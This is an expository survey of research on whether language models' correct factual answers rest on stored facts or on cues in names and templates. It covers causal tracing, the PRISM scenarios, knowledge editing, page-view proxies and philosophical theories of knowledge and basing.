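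A single wrong answer for an unfamiliar name can mean that the model has stored the fact but can't retrieve it from that name, or that its right answer for the usual name came from a cue that the unfamiliar name lacks. Training data can help distinguish these explanations. For ten models with public training text, Nishida and colleagues counted how often each person or thing was mentioned under any name and how often under the particular name in the question. When questions used the usual name, total mentions still predicted accuracy after the researchers controlled for mentions of that name (partial correlations of 0.10 to 0.20). Mentions of that name had almost no relationship with accuracy, or a slightly negative one, after they controlled for total mentions. If the models had only associated answers with the spelling of a name, mentions under other names shouldn't have helped. The effect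 is small, but it suggests that models learn some facts about the person or thing as well as associations with the name.

### Invented names and current models

Wang and Song (*When the Text Is Silent*, 2026) tested three commercial models in October 2026. For each of 995 well-known people, they created up to four control names: one with the same first name, one with the same surname, a near miss that differed by a single edit, and an unrelated synthetic name that fitted the person's region and gender. They first gave the models each name alone, asked whether the models recognized it, and told them not to guess.

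| | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real names recognized | 92.7% | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Synthetic names "recognized" | 5.1% | 19.9% | 14.5% |
| Near misses matched to the real person | 66.0% | 95.3% | 79.2% |

Some of the synthetic names may belong to real people, since the researchers excluded only names shared with someone fairly prominent. Even if a name is invented, a model may not treat the person as unknown, and a name close to a famous one usually leads the model to recall the famous person.

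Wang and Song then gave the models short texts that left out basic information, such as "Sheryl Crow likes long walks and keeps a small vegetable garden". The models had to label the person's occupation, age, country and gender using only the text, and to say when the text didn't provide enough information to determine one of these. GPT-5.6 Luna still gave the real person's occupation in 17.0% of cases, the age bracket in 14.9% and the country in 6.8%. It did so for about 1% of near misses, and never for synthetic names or names that shared only a first name or surname. The other two models never did so.

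GPT-5.6 Luna gave 359 unsupported labels to real names, and 354 of them were true of the famous person. Similar-looking names did not produce these labels, so they must have come from what the model had learned about that person. This is good behavioural evidence that a current model can answer from stored facts, though in this case it shouldn't have.

All three models often inferred gender from the name, for real and synthetic people alike, despite the instruction not to. They did not infer countries this way, but in this test they could decline to answer. A prompt such as "Sheryl Crow was born in" does not offer that option, so a model that would normally decline may still guess from the name. The name also has to be relevant to the question. *Evaluating Contextually Mediated Factual Recall in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) used prompts in which, for example, someone called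 Alex arrives in Germany and heads for the capital. Changing this person's name, including its origin, had mixed and unsystematic effects on whether the models named the right city.

### PRISM's four scenarios

Behavioural tests can show that a cue would have been enough, but not whether a model used it for a given answer. Saynova and colleagues therefore examined whether answers from cues and answers from memory leave different traces inside a model. Their method, PRISM (Precise Identification of Scenarios for Model behavior), sorts predictions by three criteria:

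1. **Fact completion.** The prompt gives a subject and a relation, and the model predicts the right kind of thing, such as a place for a birthplace.
2. **Confidence.** The prediction is among the model's top three for at least five paraphrases of the prompt.
3. **No use of heuristics.** The prediction depends on the full fact and not just on a cue in the name or template.

These yield four scenarios. The examples are from GPT-2 XL.

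| Scenario | Subjects | Further conditions | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic language modelling | Subjects of Wikipedia sentences | The original next word isn't a number or capitalized | "Nara also enjoyed success in" → "the" |
| Guesswork | Real, with few page views | The prediction is in the top three for only one paraphrase | "Sonar Kollektiv originated in" → "Russia" (in fact Berlin) |
| Heuristics recall | Invented | Confident, with exactly one type of cue | "Serok Nuvrome, a citizen of" → "Ukraine" |
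| Exact fact recall | Real, with many page views | Confident and correct, with no detected cue | "Thomas Ong is a citizen of" → "Singapore" |

The researchers treat facts about a subject as probably memorized if the subject averaged more than 1,000 page views in 2019, and as probably not memorized if it averaged fewer. The invented subjects include fantasy characters, towns, companies, bands, and people with German, Korean, Russian, French or Japanese names.

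Saynova and colleagues use three filters to detect cues. The first checks whether the prediction overlaps with the subject's name, as when GPT-2 XL predicts that "Olre Hellspirit" is originally from "Hell". The second, which resembles the person name filter of Poerner and colleagues, flags "Japan" for "Hirashima Hideyoshi" if "Japan" is among the model's top ten answers when the model is asked where that name is common. The third replaces the subject with a word such as "He" or "It" and flags the prediction if it is still in the top ten, as with the prediction that "Balo Windhair" has a citizenship of "Canada".

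They built separate datasets for GPT-2 XL and for the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, since models differ in the cues they rely on and the facts they store. Each dataset covers seven relations, including birthplace, citizenship and field of work.

| | GPT-2 XL | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic language modelling | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Guesswork | 3,282 | 2,917 | 2,822 |
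| Heuristics recall | 8,352 | 8,414 | 9,224 |
| Exact fact recall | 1,322 | 5,481 | 5,995 |

The 1,322 recall prompts for GPT-2 XL paraphrase only 191 facts, so they provide much less independent evidence than prompts about 1,322 different facts would.

### The mix of answers in CounterFact

Saynova and colleagues also applied the filters and page views to the 1,209 CounterFact prompts that GPT-2 XL had completed correctly. Of these, 510 had a possible cue: 335 in the template, 155 in a person's name and 20 in both. The name filter applies only to a few relations, such as birthplace, citizenship and native language, so it could check only 205 prompts. It flagged most of those 205.

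About 365 prompts are about subjects with fewer than 1,000 page views, which the model probably hadn't memorized. The filters found a cue in 172 of these. Another 816 prompts are about more popular subjects, and the filters found a cue in 338 of them. The remaining 478 popular-subject prompts, 40% of the total, are the best candidates for exact recall. Some of these may also be lucky guesses, since CounterFact has too few paraphrases for the team to check the model's confidence.

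Among GPT-2 XL's right answers, the filters flagged 47% of those about unpopular subjects and 41% of those about popular ones. We would expect a much larger gap if the model mostly needed cues for facts it hadn't memorized. Either page views are a poor guide to what this model has memorized, or many of the flagged cues played little part in its answers, and probably both are true to some extent.

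### Traces of each scenario

For causal tracing, which restores clean states in a run with a corrupted subject, Saynova and colleagues took 1,000 prompts from each scenario. Following Hase and colleagues, they divided each indirect effect by the total effect:

$$\mathrm{NIE}_{i,l} = \frac{P_*^{i,l}(o) - P_*(o)}{|P(o) - P_*(o)|}$$

They limited the result to between −1 and 1 because a very small total effect can otherwise produce an extreme ratio. This gives confident and hesitant answers the same weight. $o$ is the model's own prediction, which may be incorrect for the guesswork and heuristic prompts.

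Only exact recall showed a clear peak in the middle MLP layers at the last subject token. In generic language modelling and guesswork, the late layers at the last prompt token mattered most. With heuristics, no single position stood out, although the last subject token mattered more than in generic language modelling. Both Llama 2 models led to the same conclusions.

The researchers then combined 330 recall prompts with 340 heuristic and 330 guesswork prompts. The average again showed the middle-layer peak that Meng and colleagues had reported, even though the heuristic and guesswork prompts, two thirds of the total, showed no clear peak on their own.

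A calculation with invented figures shows how this can happen. Suppose that restoring the middle MLP outputs recovers 60% of the total effect for recalled facts and 10% for each of the other two kinds of answer. An equal mixture of the three averages about 27%, which could easily form a visible peak. Recalled facts can dominate even more when probabilities are averaged without dividing by the total effect, as Meng and colleagues did. If noise lowers the probability of recalled answers by 50 percentage points and that of the others by 5, restoration recovers 30, 0.5 and 0.5 points, so recalled facts contribute 97% of the average.

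Saynova and colleagues argue that an average with a middle-layer peak is compatible with such a mixture, so the average can't show that any particular answer in it, or even most of them, depended on the middle layers. They don't claim to have proved that Meng and colleagues' prompts were such a mixture. Their results also support the part of Meng and colleagues' hypothesis about recall, since the peak was clearest in the prompts most likely to involve memorized facts.

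### Attention knockout and automatic classification

Attention knockout, which stops the last position from attending to other tokens, also gave different results for each scenario. The table shows approximately how much it reduced the probability of GPT-2 XL's prediction.

| | Subject blocked | Other tokens blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Exact fact recall | 80% | 15–45% |
| Guesswork | 40% | 50% |
| Heuristics recall | Little or none | 20% |
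| Generic language modelling | 7% | 50% |

Geva and colleagues had found a loss of up to 60% for the subject. This lies between the figures for recall and guesswork, and Saynova and colleagues suggest that it is an average over the two.

They also used the logit lens, which converts internal states into token scores, to look for the layers that produce the prediction. For recalled facts, attention extracted the prediction more often than in Geva and colleagues' experiments. For heuristics, the prediction seemed to come from MLP layers at the last token of the prompt. For guesswork, attention often brought the prediction into the top ten tokens without making it a leading candidate, and late MLP layers may then have raised it further.

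When Saynova and colleagues separated the two main types of cue, blocking the subject made template-based answers more probable, which is plausible because those answers don't need the subject. But it made name-based answers only slightly less probable. This small drop is puzzling, since a model that answers "Japan" because of the name "Hirashima Hideyoshi" has to get the information from the name. The words after the name may have picked it up in lower layers and passed it on, a route that this form of knockout can miss. Or the model may have predicted "Japan" mainly for another reason, although the filter found a cue in the name. Saynova and colleagues say that the small effects need further analysis.

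Finally, they trained a small neural network to identify the scenario from a prompt's tracing results at the first and last subject tokens and the last token of the prompt. It was right 72–78% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 25% by chance. For GPT-2 XL, it identified generic language modelling most reliably. It labelled 180 of the 250 recall prompts correctly but classified 52 as heuristics. Of the prompts it labelled as recall, 80% were recall prompts.

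This is promising for detecting lucky guesses from a model's internal activity. But the network learned to distinguish PRISM's four datasets, which also differ in other ways. The recall prompts for GPT-2 XL come from so few facts that a random split would put paraphrases of the same fact in both the training and test data. Showing that the network detects recall itself would require testing it on new kinds of subject and relation.

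### Invented names compared with real ones

The recall examples use real subjects, while the heuristic examples use invented ones. GPT-2 XL's training data may well include text about Thomas Ong, but it can't include any about Serok Nuvrome. The middle-layer peak could therefore reflect the processing of a familiar name rather than the recall of a particular fact. The MLP layers that enrich the state at a name such as "Iron Man" would have less to add at a name that wasn't in the training data.

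CounterFact's subjects are real, so the heuristic answers that matter most for the argument about causal tracing are those about people in the model's training data, such as Astrid Lindgren. A model could have stored the fact that Lindgren wrote children's books and still infer "Sweden" from her name. Its middle layers might then show a peak unrelated to her birthplace. PRISM has no prompts of this kind, because its heuristic prompts use only invented subjects and its recall prompts leave out any answer with a detected cue. That rule would exclude Lindgren even if the model had memorized her birthplace.

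Invented names don't completely rule out stored facts either. GPT-2 XL associated the invented "Nina Schopenhauer" with philosophy and "Roch Chagnon" with anthropology, probably because of the philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer and the anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon. The team excluded these answers because the filters found no cue in them. But the models Wang and Song tested made similar connections with near misses, and some of PRISM's other invented names may have the same effect.

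A better comparison would use equally famous people whose names suggest the right country equally strongly, but where the model has learned only some of their birthplaces. The experimenter would need to establish which ones it has learned without relying on the answers being explained, which is difficult. One option is to train a model on invented biographies that omit some birthplaces, so that the experimenter knows which facts it could have stored.

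### Page views as a measure of memory

PRISM uses page views because researchers rarely know how often a fact appeared in a model's training data. The idea comes from *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022), which tested ten models on about 14,000 questions and found that they answered more accurately about people and things with more page views. Saynova and colleagues call the correlation strong, but it was roughly 0.4 for the best version of GPT-3 and about 0.1 for GPT-Neo 1.3B, which is close in size to GPT-2 XL. A count above 1,000 page views is therefore weak evidence by itself that a model of that size has memorized a given fact.

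The correlation also depends on the relation. Models usually answered correctly when asked which country something is in, and their accuracy on these questions showed no trend with popularity. *When Not to Trust Language Models* attributes this to cues that make the answers easy to guess. The paper also notes that page views change over time and may not match how often people write about a subject.

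A more recent check seems to give page views more support, but only as a measure of how familiar a model is with a name. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) compared page views with the average log-probability that 22 models assigned to the tokens of a name. The correlation averaged 0.70 and was positive for every model. A model can be familiar with a name without having stored the person's birthplace. If page views mainly track familiarity, PRISM's categories may separate known names from unknown ones better than they separate recalled facts from guesses.

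PRISM combines page views with three other criteria. An answer counts as exact recall only if it is also correct, stable across five paraphrases and free of detected cues. If the filters work, these criteria together are much stronger evidence than any one of them.

### Cues that filters miss and cues that models don't use

The filters miss some cues. GPT-2 XL made 1,771 confident predictions about invented subjects for which the filters detected no cue, compared with the 8,352 that went into the heuristics dataset. Since these subjects don't exist, the model must have used a cue the filters missed or confused the subjects with real ones. More than half of the missed cases concern invented capital cities. Their names may resemble those of towns in a particular country, and PRISM has no name filter for places.

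The recall dataset may contain similar cases. Ong is a common surname in Singapore, so even Thomas Ong's citizenship is fairly easy to guess. Another recall prompt, for GPT-2 XL, is about the origin of Shibuya-kei, a style of music named after a district of Tokyo. A model could answer "Japan" because the name looks Japanese. A third, for Llama 2 7B, is about where the Byzantine emperor Nikephoros III Botaneiates died. Constantinople would be a good guess for almost anyone with a name like that.

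The opposite error is to assume that a model used a cue because one was available. The filters show what the model predicts from part of the prompt, but not how it reached its answer to the whole prompt. Saynova and colleagues acknowledge that the filters show only that the model may have used a heuristic.

There is some evidence that template cues matter. In 22 of the 1,209 CounterFact prompts, adding noise to the subject made GPT-2 XL's answer *more* probable, and 18 of these had a flagged template. One recurring template ends in "is affiliated with the religion of", which the model always completed with "Islam". In another 37 prompts, noise lowered the answer's probability by less than 40%. They include "professionally plays the sport of ice", after which "hockey" is the obvious next word for any player. Across all 1,209 prompts, answers with a flagged template tended to lose a smaller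 share of their probability when noise was added to the subject (a correlation of −0.41).

The same test doesn't work for names, because noise corrupts both the cue and any stored facts about the person. Isolating the cue would require swapping in a similarly named person from another country, or removing the association between names and countries while leaving facts about individuals intact.

### Unequal confidence

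The scenarios also differ in the model's confidence. A prompt can count as heuristic or recall only if the model makes the same prediction for at least five paraphrases, while guesswork prompts are those whose prediction appears only once. A difference between guesswork and recall could therefore come from confidence rather than memory.

PRISM's measure of confidence can include predictions with low probabilities, because a token can rank third for five paraphrases and still be improbable. The main traces use prompts whose predictions had high probabilities. When Saynova and colleagues traced prompts with low-probability predictions from the same scenarios, the last token of the prompt had a larger effect in both GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B. They suggest that their measure of confidence may need improvement, or that models may process high- and low-probability predictions differently.

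Either explanation complicates their reading of the late effect at the last token as a possible sign that the model isn't recalling a fact. A model that has stored a fact only weakly might also depend more on the late layers. Dividing by the total effect doesn't solve this, since it changes each prompt's weight in the average but not how the model processed the prompt. A fairer test would match recalled and guessed answers by probability before comparing their traces.

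## Arguments over whether correct answers rest on stored facts

Research on tracing, editing and cues has led to three arguments about where a model's correct answers come from. The argument from tracing concludes that the answers rest on stored facts, the one from editing that the facts aren't stored where tracing locates them, and the one from cues that many of the answers are lucky guesses. Writing out the premises of each argument makes it easier to see which premises the experiments support.

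### The argument from restoration

1. When noise has corrupted the subject's name, restoring a middle-layer state at the last subject token brings back the correct answer.
2. A state that does this carries a fact that the model has retrieved from its weights.
3. If that state carries the fact, the model's ordinary answer rests on it.
4. So the correct answer rests on a stored fact.

The first premise holds for the averages in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J but not for every prompt. A defender can restrict the argument to prompts with the early peak in their own traces, but then the argument would not apply to other prompts.

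Most of the dispute is about the second premise. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes a mechanism that would make it true. In the paper's idealized example, the first matrix of an MLP layer combines "Golden Gate" and "Bridge" into a single feature, a direction in activation space that represents the bridge. The nonlinear function passes the feature on only if it is strong enough. The second matrix then adds directions for what the layer associates with the bridge, perhaps "San Francisco" with a weight of 0.9, "completed in 1937" with 1.0 and "designed by Joseph Strauss" with 0.8. A state saved after this layer would contain all three facts, so restoring it would restore facts the model had already retrieved.

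However, a state saved before this layer contains only information identifying the bridge, not its city. Restoring that state would also bring back "San Francisco", because the layer would then add the city as usual. Recovering the answer therefore doesn't show that the restored state already contained the fact. Meng and colleagues' freezing experiment makes it unlikely that later MLP layers at the same token supply the city, but attention heads still could.

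The state might also carry something more general than the fact, such as "American landmark". Beckmann and Queloz discuss how to rule this out for a single feature. Researchers at Anthropic found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in images. A feature for bridges or famous landmarks in general could respond the same way, so the researchers checked that this one activated most strongly only for the Golden Gate Bridge. They also amplified it to see whether it affected the output, and the model began to describe itself as the bridge. Causal tracing, like the amplification test, shows that a state has an effect, but it does not check whether that effect is specific to one fact.

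Even a state that encodes the right object may not encode the relation. For example, a model may associate Paul McCartney with Britain without encoding that he was born there.

The third premise applies findings from a damaged run to a normal one, where the model might use another path. Experiments that damage normal runs reduce this concern, since blocking attention to the subject greatly lowers the probability of the answer. But they support the premise only for the subject's position, not for any particular fact that the model computes there.

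### The argument from editing

1. A fact should be easiest to change in the layer that stores it.
2. For many facts, the layer where the trace peaks is not where the fact is easiest to change.
3. So the layer where the trace peaks doesn't store the fact.

The evidence for the second premise comes mainly from GPT-J, where Hase and colleagues found almost no relationship between tracing results and editing success. Edits succeeded in nearly every layer they tried, so one could object that the layers differed little in how easy they were to edit, which left little for tracing to predict.

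Park and Jo made a related comparison for their two diffusion models. In LLaDA, the correlation between tracing effects and editing success across layers was 0.98. In Dream, it was only 0.33, because edits kept working in layers where the tracing effect had already declined. Two other ways of finding important layers, one based on gradients and one on disabling MLP layers, agreed closely with tracing in both models, so the mismatch in Dream isn't specific to tracing.

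LLaDA's high correlation doesn't contradict the GPT-J result, because Park and Jo compared layers, while Hase and colleagues also compared facts. If every fact in a model had the same profile across layers, tracing could identify the best layers for editing in general but couldn't show which facts to edit at which layers.

The first premise is the weaker one. An edit can override a fact without replacing it, by inserting a stronger signal somewhere between the subject's name and the answer. We would then expect edits to work in many layers that play no special part in recall, as they did in Dream. Even erasing a fact need not be easiest where the model stores it, because suppressing the answer from another layer would also have counted as erasure in Hase and colleagues' test. We could rely on the premise only for an edit that removes the original association and does nothing else.

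Rejecting the premise also weakens the argument that middle layers store facts. If edits succeed by overriding the original fact, then ROME's success in editing a middle layer is not evidence that the layer stored that fact.

People sometimes take the argument to show more than it does. Even if it is right that layer 17 doesn't store the location of the Space Needle, several earlier layers or the attention heads might, and "Seattle" would then still rest on a stored fact.

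Hase and colleagues suggested that understanding a mechanism better may not always help people change a model's behaviour. Niu and colleagues agree that tracing does not show where editing will work best, but they attribute this to the editing method. Tracing pointed to both MLP layers and attention, while ROME changes only an MLP layer. They expect that studying the whole circuit that produces an answer will give people better control. They may be right, but nobody has shown this for facts, and when Meng and colleagues edited attention weights, the new answer carried over poorly to other questions.

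### The argument from cues

1. For many correct answers, a cue in the name or the template would have been enough.
2. If a cue would have been enough, the model answered from the cue.
3. A correct answer from a cue is a lucky guess.
4. So many correct answers are lucky guesses.

PRISM's filters provide much of the evidence for the first premise, but they don't quite establish it. Some of them flag an answer if it is among the model's top ten predictions without the full prompt, even though ranking tenth would not have been enough to make it the model's answer.

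The second premise wrongly assumes that the model used a cue because the cue was available. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* compares a similar problem about reasons to a table with four legs at the corners and a fifth in the middle. The fifth leg might be able to hold the table up alone, but that doesn't mean the other four bear no weight. Similarly, Federico Fellini's name might be enough for the model to answer "Italy" while a stored fact about him also contributes.

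The premise has some merit, because a model stores a fact in training only insofar as this improves its predictions, and there is less to gain if the name already makes "Italy" very likely. But Beckmann and Queloz argue that this reasoning is a poor guide to large models, which have room for many mechanisms and little pressure to keep only one for each task. Their example is the prompt "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", given to Claude 3.5. Words like "plays" and "sport" raise the scores of several sports, including basketball and football, while the name raises basketball and suppresses the alternatives. The answer comes from both pathways together. This doesn't show that every answer with an available cue also has a stored fact behind it, but it does make it risky to conclude that no fact is stored just because a cue is available.

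Whether a correct answer based on a cue is lucky depends on the cue. "Fiat" is not a lucky answer to who makes the Fiat Multipla, because the question contains the answer. Correctly guessing a country from a name is lucky only in the sense that the model would have given the same answer if the name had been misleading.

### A causal condition for a single answer

These arguments all move from general findings to particular answers. To judge a single answer, we need a condition that the answer itself can meet or fail. Alvin Goldman's "A Causal Theory of Knowing" (1967) offers a starting point. As *Gettiering Goldman* (2011) summarizes the theory, someone with a justified true belief has knowledge exactly when there is a causal connection between the belief and the fact it is about. In Gettier's example, Smith's belief fails this test because the coins in his own pocket did not help cause it.

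Suppose a model gives the correct object $o$ for subject $s$ and relation $r$. We can say that the answer meets the causal condition if:

1. the fact led people to write text that states it,
2. training on such text created an association between $s$, $r$ and $o$ in the weights, and
3. that association increased the lead of $o$ over its rivals in this run ($\Delta > 0$ in the earlier notation).

An answer that the model infers from other facts, such as the venue of Oasis's first gig, doesn't meet the condition for the fact in question, but it may do so for the facts used in the inference.

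The second clause has to mention the subject because otherwise guesses based on names would pass. A model could have learned that Swedish-looking names go with Sweden from thousands of facts, including Astrid Lindgren's birth there. Her birthplace may therefore have contributed slightly even to a guess based on her name.

Philosophers call a connection like this a deviant causal chain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from Alvin Plantinga in which someone is so startled to see Sylvia that he drops his tea, scalds his leg and comes to believe that his leg hurts. Seeing Sylvia helped cause this belief, but it isn't his evidence for it.

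Goldman's theory might also count some guesses as knowledge, since it lets a fact and a belief be connected through a common cause. Someone who sees a fire in the fireplace can know that smoke is coming out of the chimney, because the fire caused both the smoke and the belief. Similarly, Lindgren's parents were Swedes living in Sweden, which explains both her birthplace and the first name, "Astrid", that a guess would be based on. Goldman required people to reconstruct the important links of the causal chain correctly. This might exclude guesses that rely only on a rule about names, but it is unclear what the requirement would mean for a model that answers with a single token. Requiring an association with the particular subject is simpler and closer to what experiments can test.

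#### Which findings bear on it

Calderon and colleagues' encoding tests provide evidence about the second clause. Causal tracing and attention knockout provide only rough evidence about the third, because they disrupt or restore much more than one association.

Nief and colleagues come closest to testing the second and third together, because they controlled both the training text and where the resulting weights were applied. But the films described in that text were invented, so the causal chain began with a text rather than a fact.

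GPT-5.6 Luna tends to add true details about famous people, and this is the best behavioural evidence on whether correct answers about real people rest on stored facts. ROME's edits are much less relevant to ordinary answers because they test an association that the experimenter inserted.

#### Answers with several causes

The third clause concerns whether the association helped, not whether the answer would disappear without it. This difference matters on some accounts of what it means to base a belief on a reason. *Epistemic basing relation* (Bondy, 2017) describes a dispositional account, on which a belief is based on a reason if the person would tend to revise or abandon the belief on losing that reason. In the earlier Fellini example, the model still answers "Italy" if either the name's contribution or the stored fact's is removed. Applied to the model, the dispositional account would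 therefore imply that the answer rests on neither.

Kevin McCain's account, also described in the Stanford Encyclopedia, works better here. Roughly, a set of reasons is the basis of a belief if each reason is a direct and actual cause of the belief, and the set would be enough to cause it with all the other direct causes switched off. The fact about Fellini meets these conditions, and so does his name.

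The Colosseum example is different because neither the subject nor the relation favoured only "Italy". On McCain's account, the answer is based on the two together. Neither is the complete fact that the Colosseum is in Italy, although the answer clearly depends on something the model learned about the Colosseum.

### Why storing a fact isn't enough for knowledge

A model can store a fact but base its answer on something else. The philosopher Keith Lehrer's story of a lawyer, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia, is a similar case. The lawyer's client has committed seven murders, and everyone believes he committed an eighth. The lawyer believes him innocent of the eighth because of a card reading. He later works out a complicated and correct argument for the same conclusion, but the argument alone could never have overcome his wish to see the case closed, so his belief still depends on the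 cards.

Lehrer thought the argument could still give the lawyer knowledge. Goldman thought it wrong to say that the lawyer knows its conclusion if he believes it only because of the cards. A model that stores Lindgren's birthplace but answers from her name alone is in the lawyer's position.

Marshall Swain sided with Lehrer. Roughly, his account also counts a reason as a basis for a belief if it would have caused the belief had the actual cause been missing. Some attention heads take over only when others fail, so on a view like Swain's, a stored fact that works only as a backup could count as a basis for the answer. That may be acceptable in a theory of justification, but it doesn't explain what produced the answer in a normal run.

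A model can also store a false claim in the same way as a true one, for example when its training text often repeats a wrong birthplace. Goldman (1976), in *Discrimination and Perceptual Knowledge*, replaced the requirement that a belief be causally connected to the fact with the requirement that reliable mechanisms produce it. This deals with the problem of bad sources, but it may again let guesses count as knowledge, since a rule for guessing birthplaces from names can be quite reliable for people in general but useless for telling Astrid Lindgren from a Lindgren born in Minnesota. *Gettiering Goldman* argues that even a justified true belief with the right causal connection can fall short of knowledge. The causal condition is therefore better suited to testing what an answer relies on than to defining what a model knows.

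#### Five definitions and a survey

Fierro and colleagues adapted five philosophical definitions of knowledge to language models and asked 105 people how much they agreed with each. About half of the respondents were philosophers, and just over a third were computer scientists. The table gives the share who clearly agreed or disagreed.

| Definition | What it requires of a model, besides a true answer | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
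|---|---|---|---|
| True belief | Confidence in the answer and whatever follows from it, and in nothing that contradicts it | 49% disagreed | 52% agreed |
| Justified true belief | Confidence and a justification, such as sound reasoning or a source in the training text | 47% agreed | 57% agreed |
| Knowledge as basic | The fact is in the model's "knowledge bank" | 84% disagreed | 57% disagreed |
| Intellectual virtue | Confidence that results only from aiming at the truth | 62% agreed | 57% agreed |
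| Useful prediction | Confidence that usually leads to correct answers on relevant related questions | 60% disagreed | 36% disagreed, 31% agreed |

Respondents judged short, general statements of the definitions and may have judged the versions for models differently. The definition closest to mere storage was the least popular in both groups. The definition most popular among philosophers, intellectual virtue, is also the one most concerned with lucky guesses. Fierro and colleagues suggest that researchers could apply it by learning to distinguish recall from guessing inside a model. It remains unclear what it would mean for a model to aim at the truth.

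Among philosophers, 11% thought that current language models know things and 54% thought they don't, compared with 34% and 31% of computer scientists. More people in both groups thought that models could know things in theory (24% of philosophers and 55% of computer scientists). Fierro and colleagues published the survey in 2024, and opinions may have changed since.

Whether a model counts as knowing an answer can depend on the definition of knowledge. Fierro and colleagues asked Llama 3 8B a few questions as an illustration, and it correctly answered that platypuses are mammals and that they have fur. It also answered that platypuses lay eggs and that mammals don't, which together imply that platypuses aren't mammals. By the first definition, therefore, the model doesn't know that platypuses are mammals. It does by the second, because it could explain its answer step by step, and by the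 fifth, because "mammals don't lay eggs" is usually true. None of these verdicts depends on whether the model had stored an association between platypuses and mammals or worked out the answer from the fur.

### Knowledge or patterns of words

Niu and colleagues deny that MLP weights store knowledge, partly because ROME's edits often failed to carry over to synonyms and reversed statements. Their reasoning resembles the first definition in the table, under which knowing a fact requires accepting whatever follows from it.

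In BERT, the knowledge neurons for grammar were about as concentrated as those for facts and lay in the same upper layers. Yet changing a fact's neurons often failed to change the answer. Niu and colleagues cite success rates between 1.66% and 47.86%, depending on the model and dataset. They describe these neurons as places where information is concentrated, while the rest of the model determines the final answer.

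This is a strong case against identifying a fact with a handful of neurons, but it is less convincing against stored facts in general. The failures with synonyms and reversed questions concern associations that ROME inserted. Fierro and colleagues point out that researchers who study editing usually count a fact as known after one correct completion, but expect an edit to carry over to other wordings. Some of the original facts might have failed the same tests.

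Niu and colleagues' denial of knowledge also concerns the MLP weights. A whole model might contain knowledge that none of its layers contains, and Niu and colleagues recommend studying attention and the layers together.

### Tacit knowledge

Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, defends a weaker claim, that some models have tacit knowledge. She takes the notion from the philosopher Martin Davies, who placed it between explicit knowledge of a rule and mere conformity to it. A program has explicit knowledge of a rule if the rule is written in it for a programmer to read. A network conforms to a rule if its behaviour fits the rule, whatever produces that behaviour. For example, a network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs may conform equally well to a rule about ears and a rule about pupils. Tacit knowledge requires an internal structure that guides the behaviour, even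 if nobody can easily read it. Budding leaves aside whether this counts as knowledge in any stronger sense.

Davies set three constraints:

- **Semantic description.** The system's inputs and outputs stand for something.
- **Causal systematicity.** When several inputs and outputs share a pattern of meaning, a single internal cause, which Davies calls a causal common factor, accounts for all of them.
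- **Syntactic structure.** The inputs that belong together share a property that makes the system process them through that common factor.

Budding gives the example of a small network that answers "Paris" or "Berlin" to questions about landmarks. If one component handles every question about the Eiffel Tower, changing it changes all those answers. If the network has memorized each question separately, changing one connection affects only one answer.

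A language model easily meets the first constraint, since its inputs and outputs are words. Davies himself thought that neural networks like these would fail the third. The pattern of activity for "coffee" is slightly different in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", so there may be no property that all inputs about coffee share.

Budding proposes a looser version, which requires only that inputs with similar meanings produce nearby vectors. This seems a reasonable change, but she attributes the nearness mostly to the embedding layer, which turns words into vectors at the start. In GPT-type models, these initial vectors depend only on the token and its position. The phrases "toothache" and "tooth pain" can therefore get nearby vectors only in later layers, and Niu and colleagues' results suggest that these vectors aren't always close enough.

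#### What the editing mismatch does to this case

Budding relies on Meng and colleagues for evidence of causal systematicity. She describes the model they studied as GPT-J, though most of their experiments used GPT-2 XL. ROME's edits carried over to most paraphrases and left answers about most other subjects unchanged. A causal common factor should behave this way, so she takes the edited MLP layer to be one, though she calls the evidence preliminary.

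She also responds to Hase and colleagues' results, arguing that tracing may not reliably find the common factors, which might extend over several layers. This defends the idea of tacit knowledge because Davies requires a shared cause but doesn't require it to be in a single layer.

However, if edits can override a fact from many layers, a successful edit doesn't show that the edited layer was a common factor beforehand. An edit that carries over to paraphrases and spares other subjects doesn't show this either, because ROME ties the new value to the subject's name, which appears in the paraphrases but not in prompts about other subjects. Both results are evidence about the new association, which the experimenter designed to have these properties.

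The state at the name is a common factor in answering every question that follows the name, including questions about the Space Needle's height and architect. It therefore corresponds to the subject, not to the fact that the Space Needle is in Seattle. Tacit knowledge of that fact would need a factor shared by the different ways of asking where the building is. Chen and colleagues' results count against finding such a factor in MLP neurons, because the neurons for most facts in Llama 3 8B changed with the wording. It might still exist in attention heads or in a larger group of components.

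Damaging the existing association would give better evidence. If the model then got every wording of one question about the Space Needle wrong but still answered other questions about it correctly, the damaged part would be a good candidate for a common factor behind the answers to that question.

The same experiment could separate facts from cues, which Davies's constraints don't do by themselves. A rule linking Swedish names to Sweden would also be a common factor, and a model could have tacit knowledge of it. If damaging the part of the model that produces "Sweden" for Astrid Lindgren also changed the answers for other people with Swedish names, the model had been using the rule. If only the answers about Lindgren changed, the model had learned something about her.

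### Facts among other mechanisms

Beckmann and Queloz sort models' abilities into three tiers of understanding. Conceptual understanding links different descriptions of one thing, such as the many ways of referring to the Golden Gate Bridge. State-of-the-world understanding links concepts into facts. Principled understanding replaces many separate facts with a rule that generates them. The clearest example of this third tier is a small model that first memorized sums in modular arithmetic and later learned a general method based on rotations around a circle.

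On this view, a right answer about Michael Jordan can reflect a real connection between the man and basketball. But Beckmann and Queloz also think models are a "motley mix" in which such connections operate beside memorized phrases and shallow shortcuts, and the sounder mechanisms don't always determine the answer. In studies they cite, models had a circuit that processed the logical form of an argument, but implausible premises still made them less likely to accept a valid conclusion. Beckmann and Queloz infer that even broad success is a poor reason to trust a model the way we trust a person who understands a subject, since we can't tell from success which mechanisms produced it.

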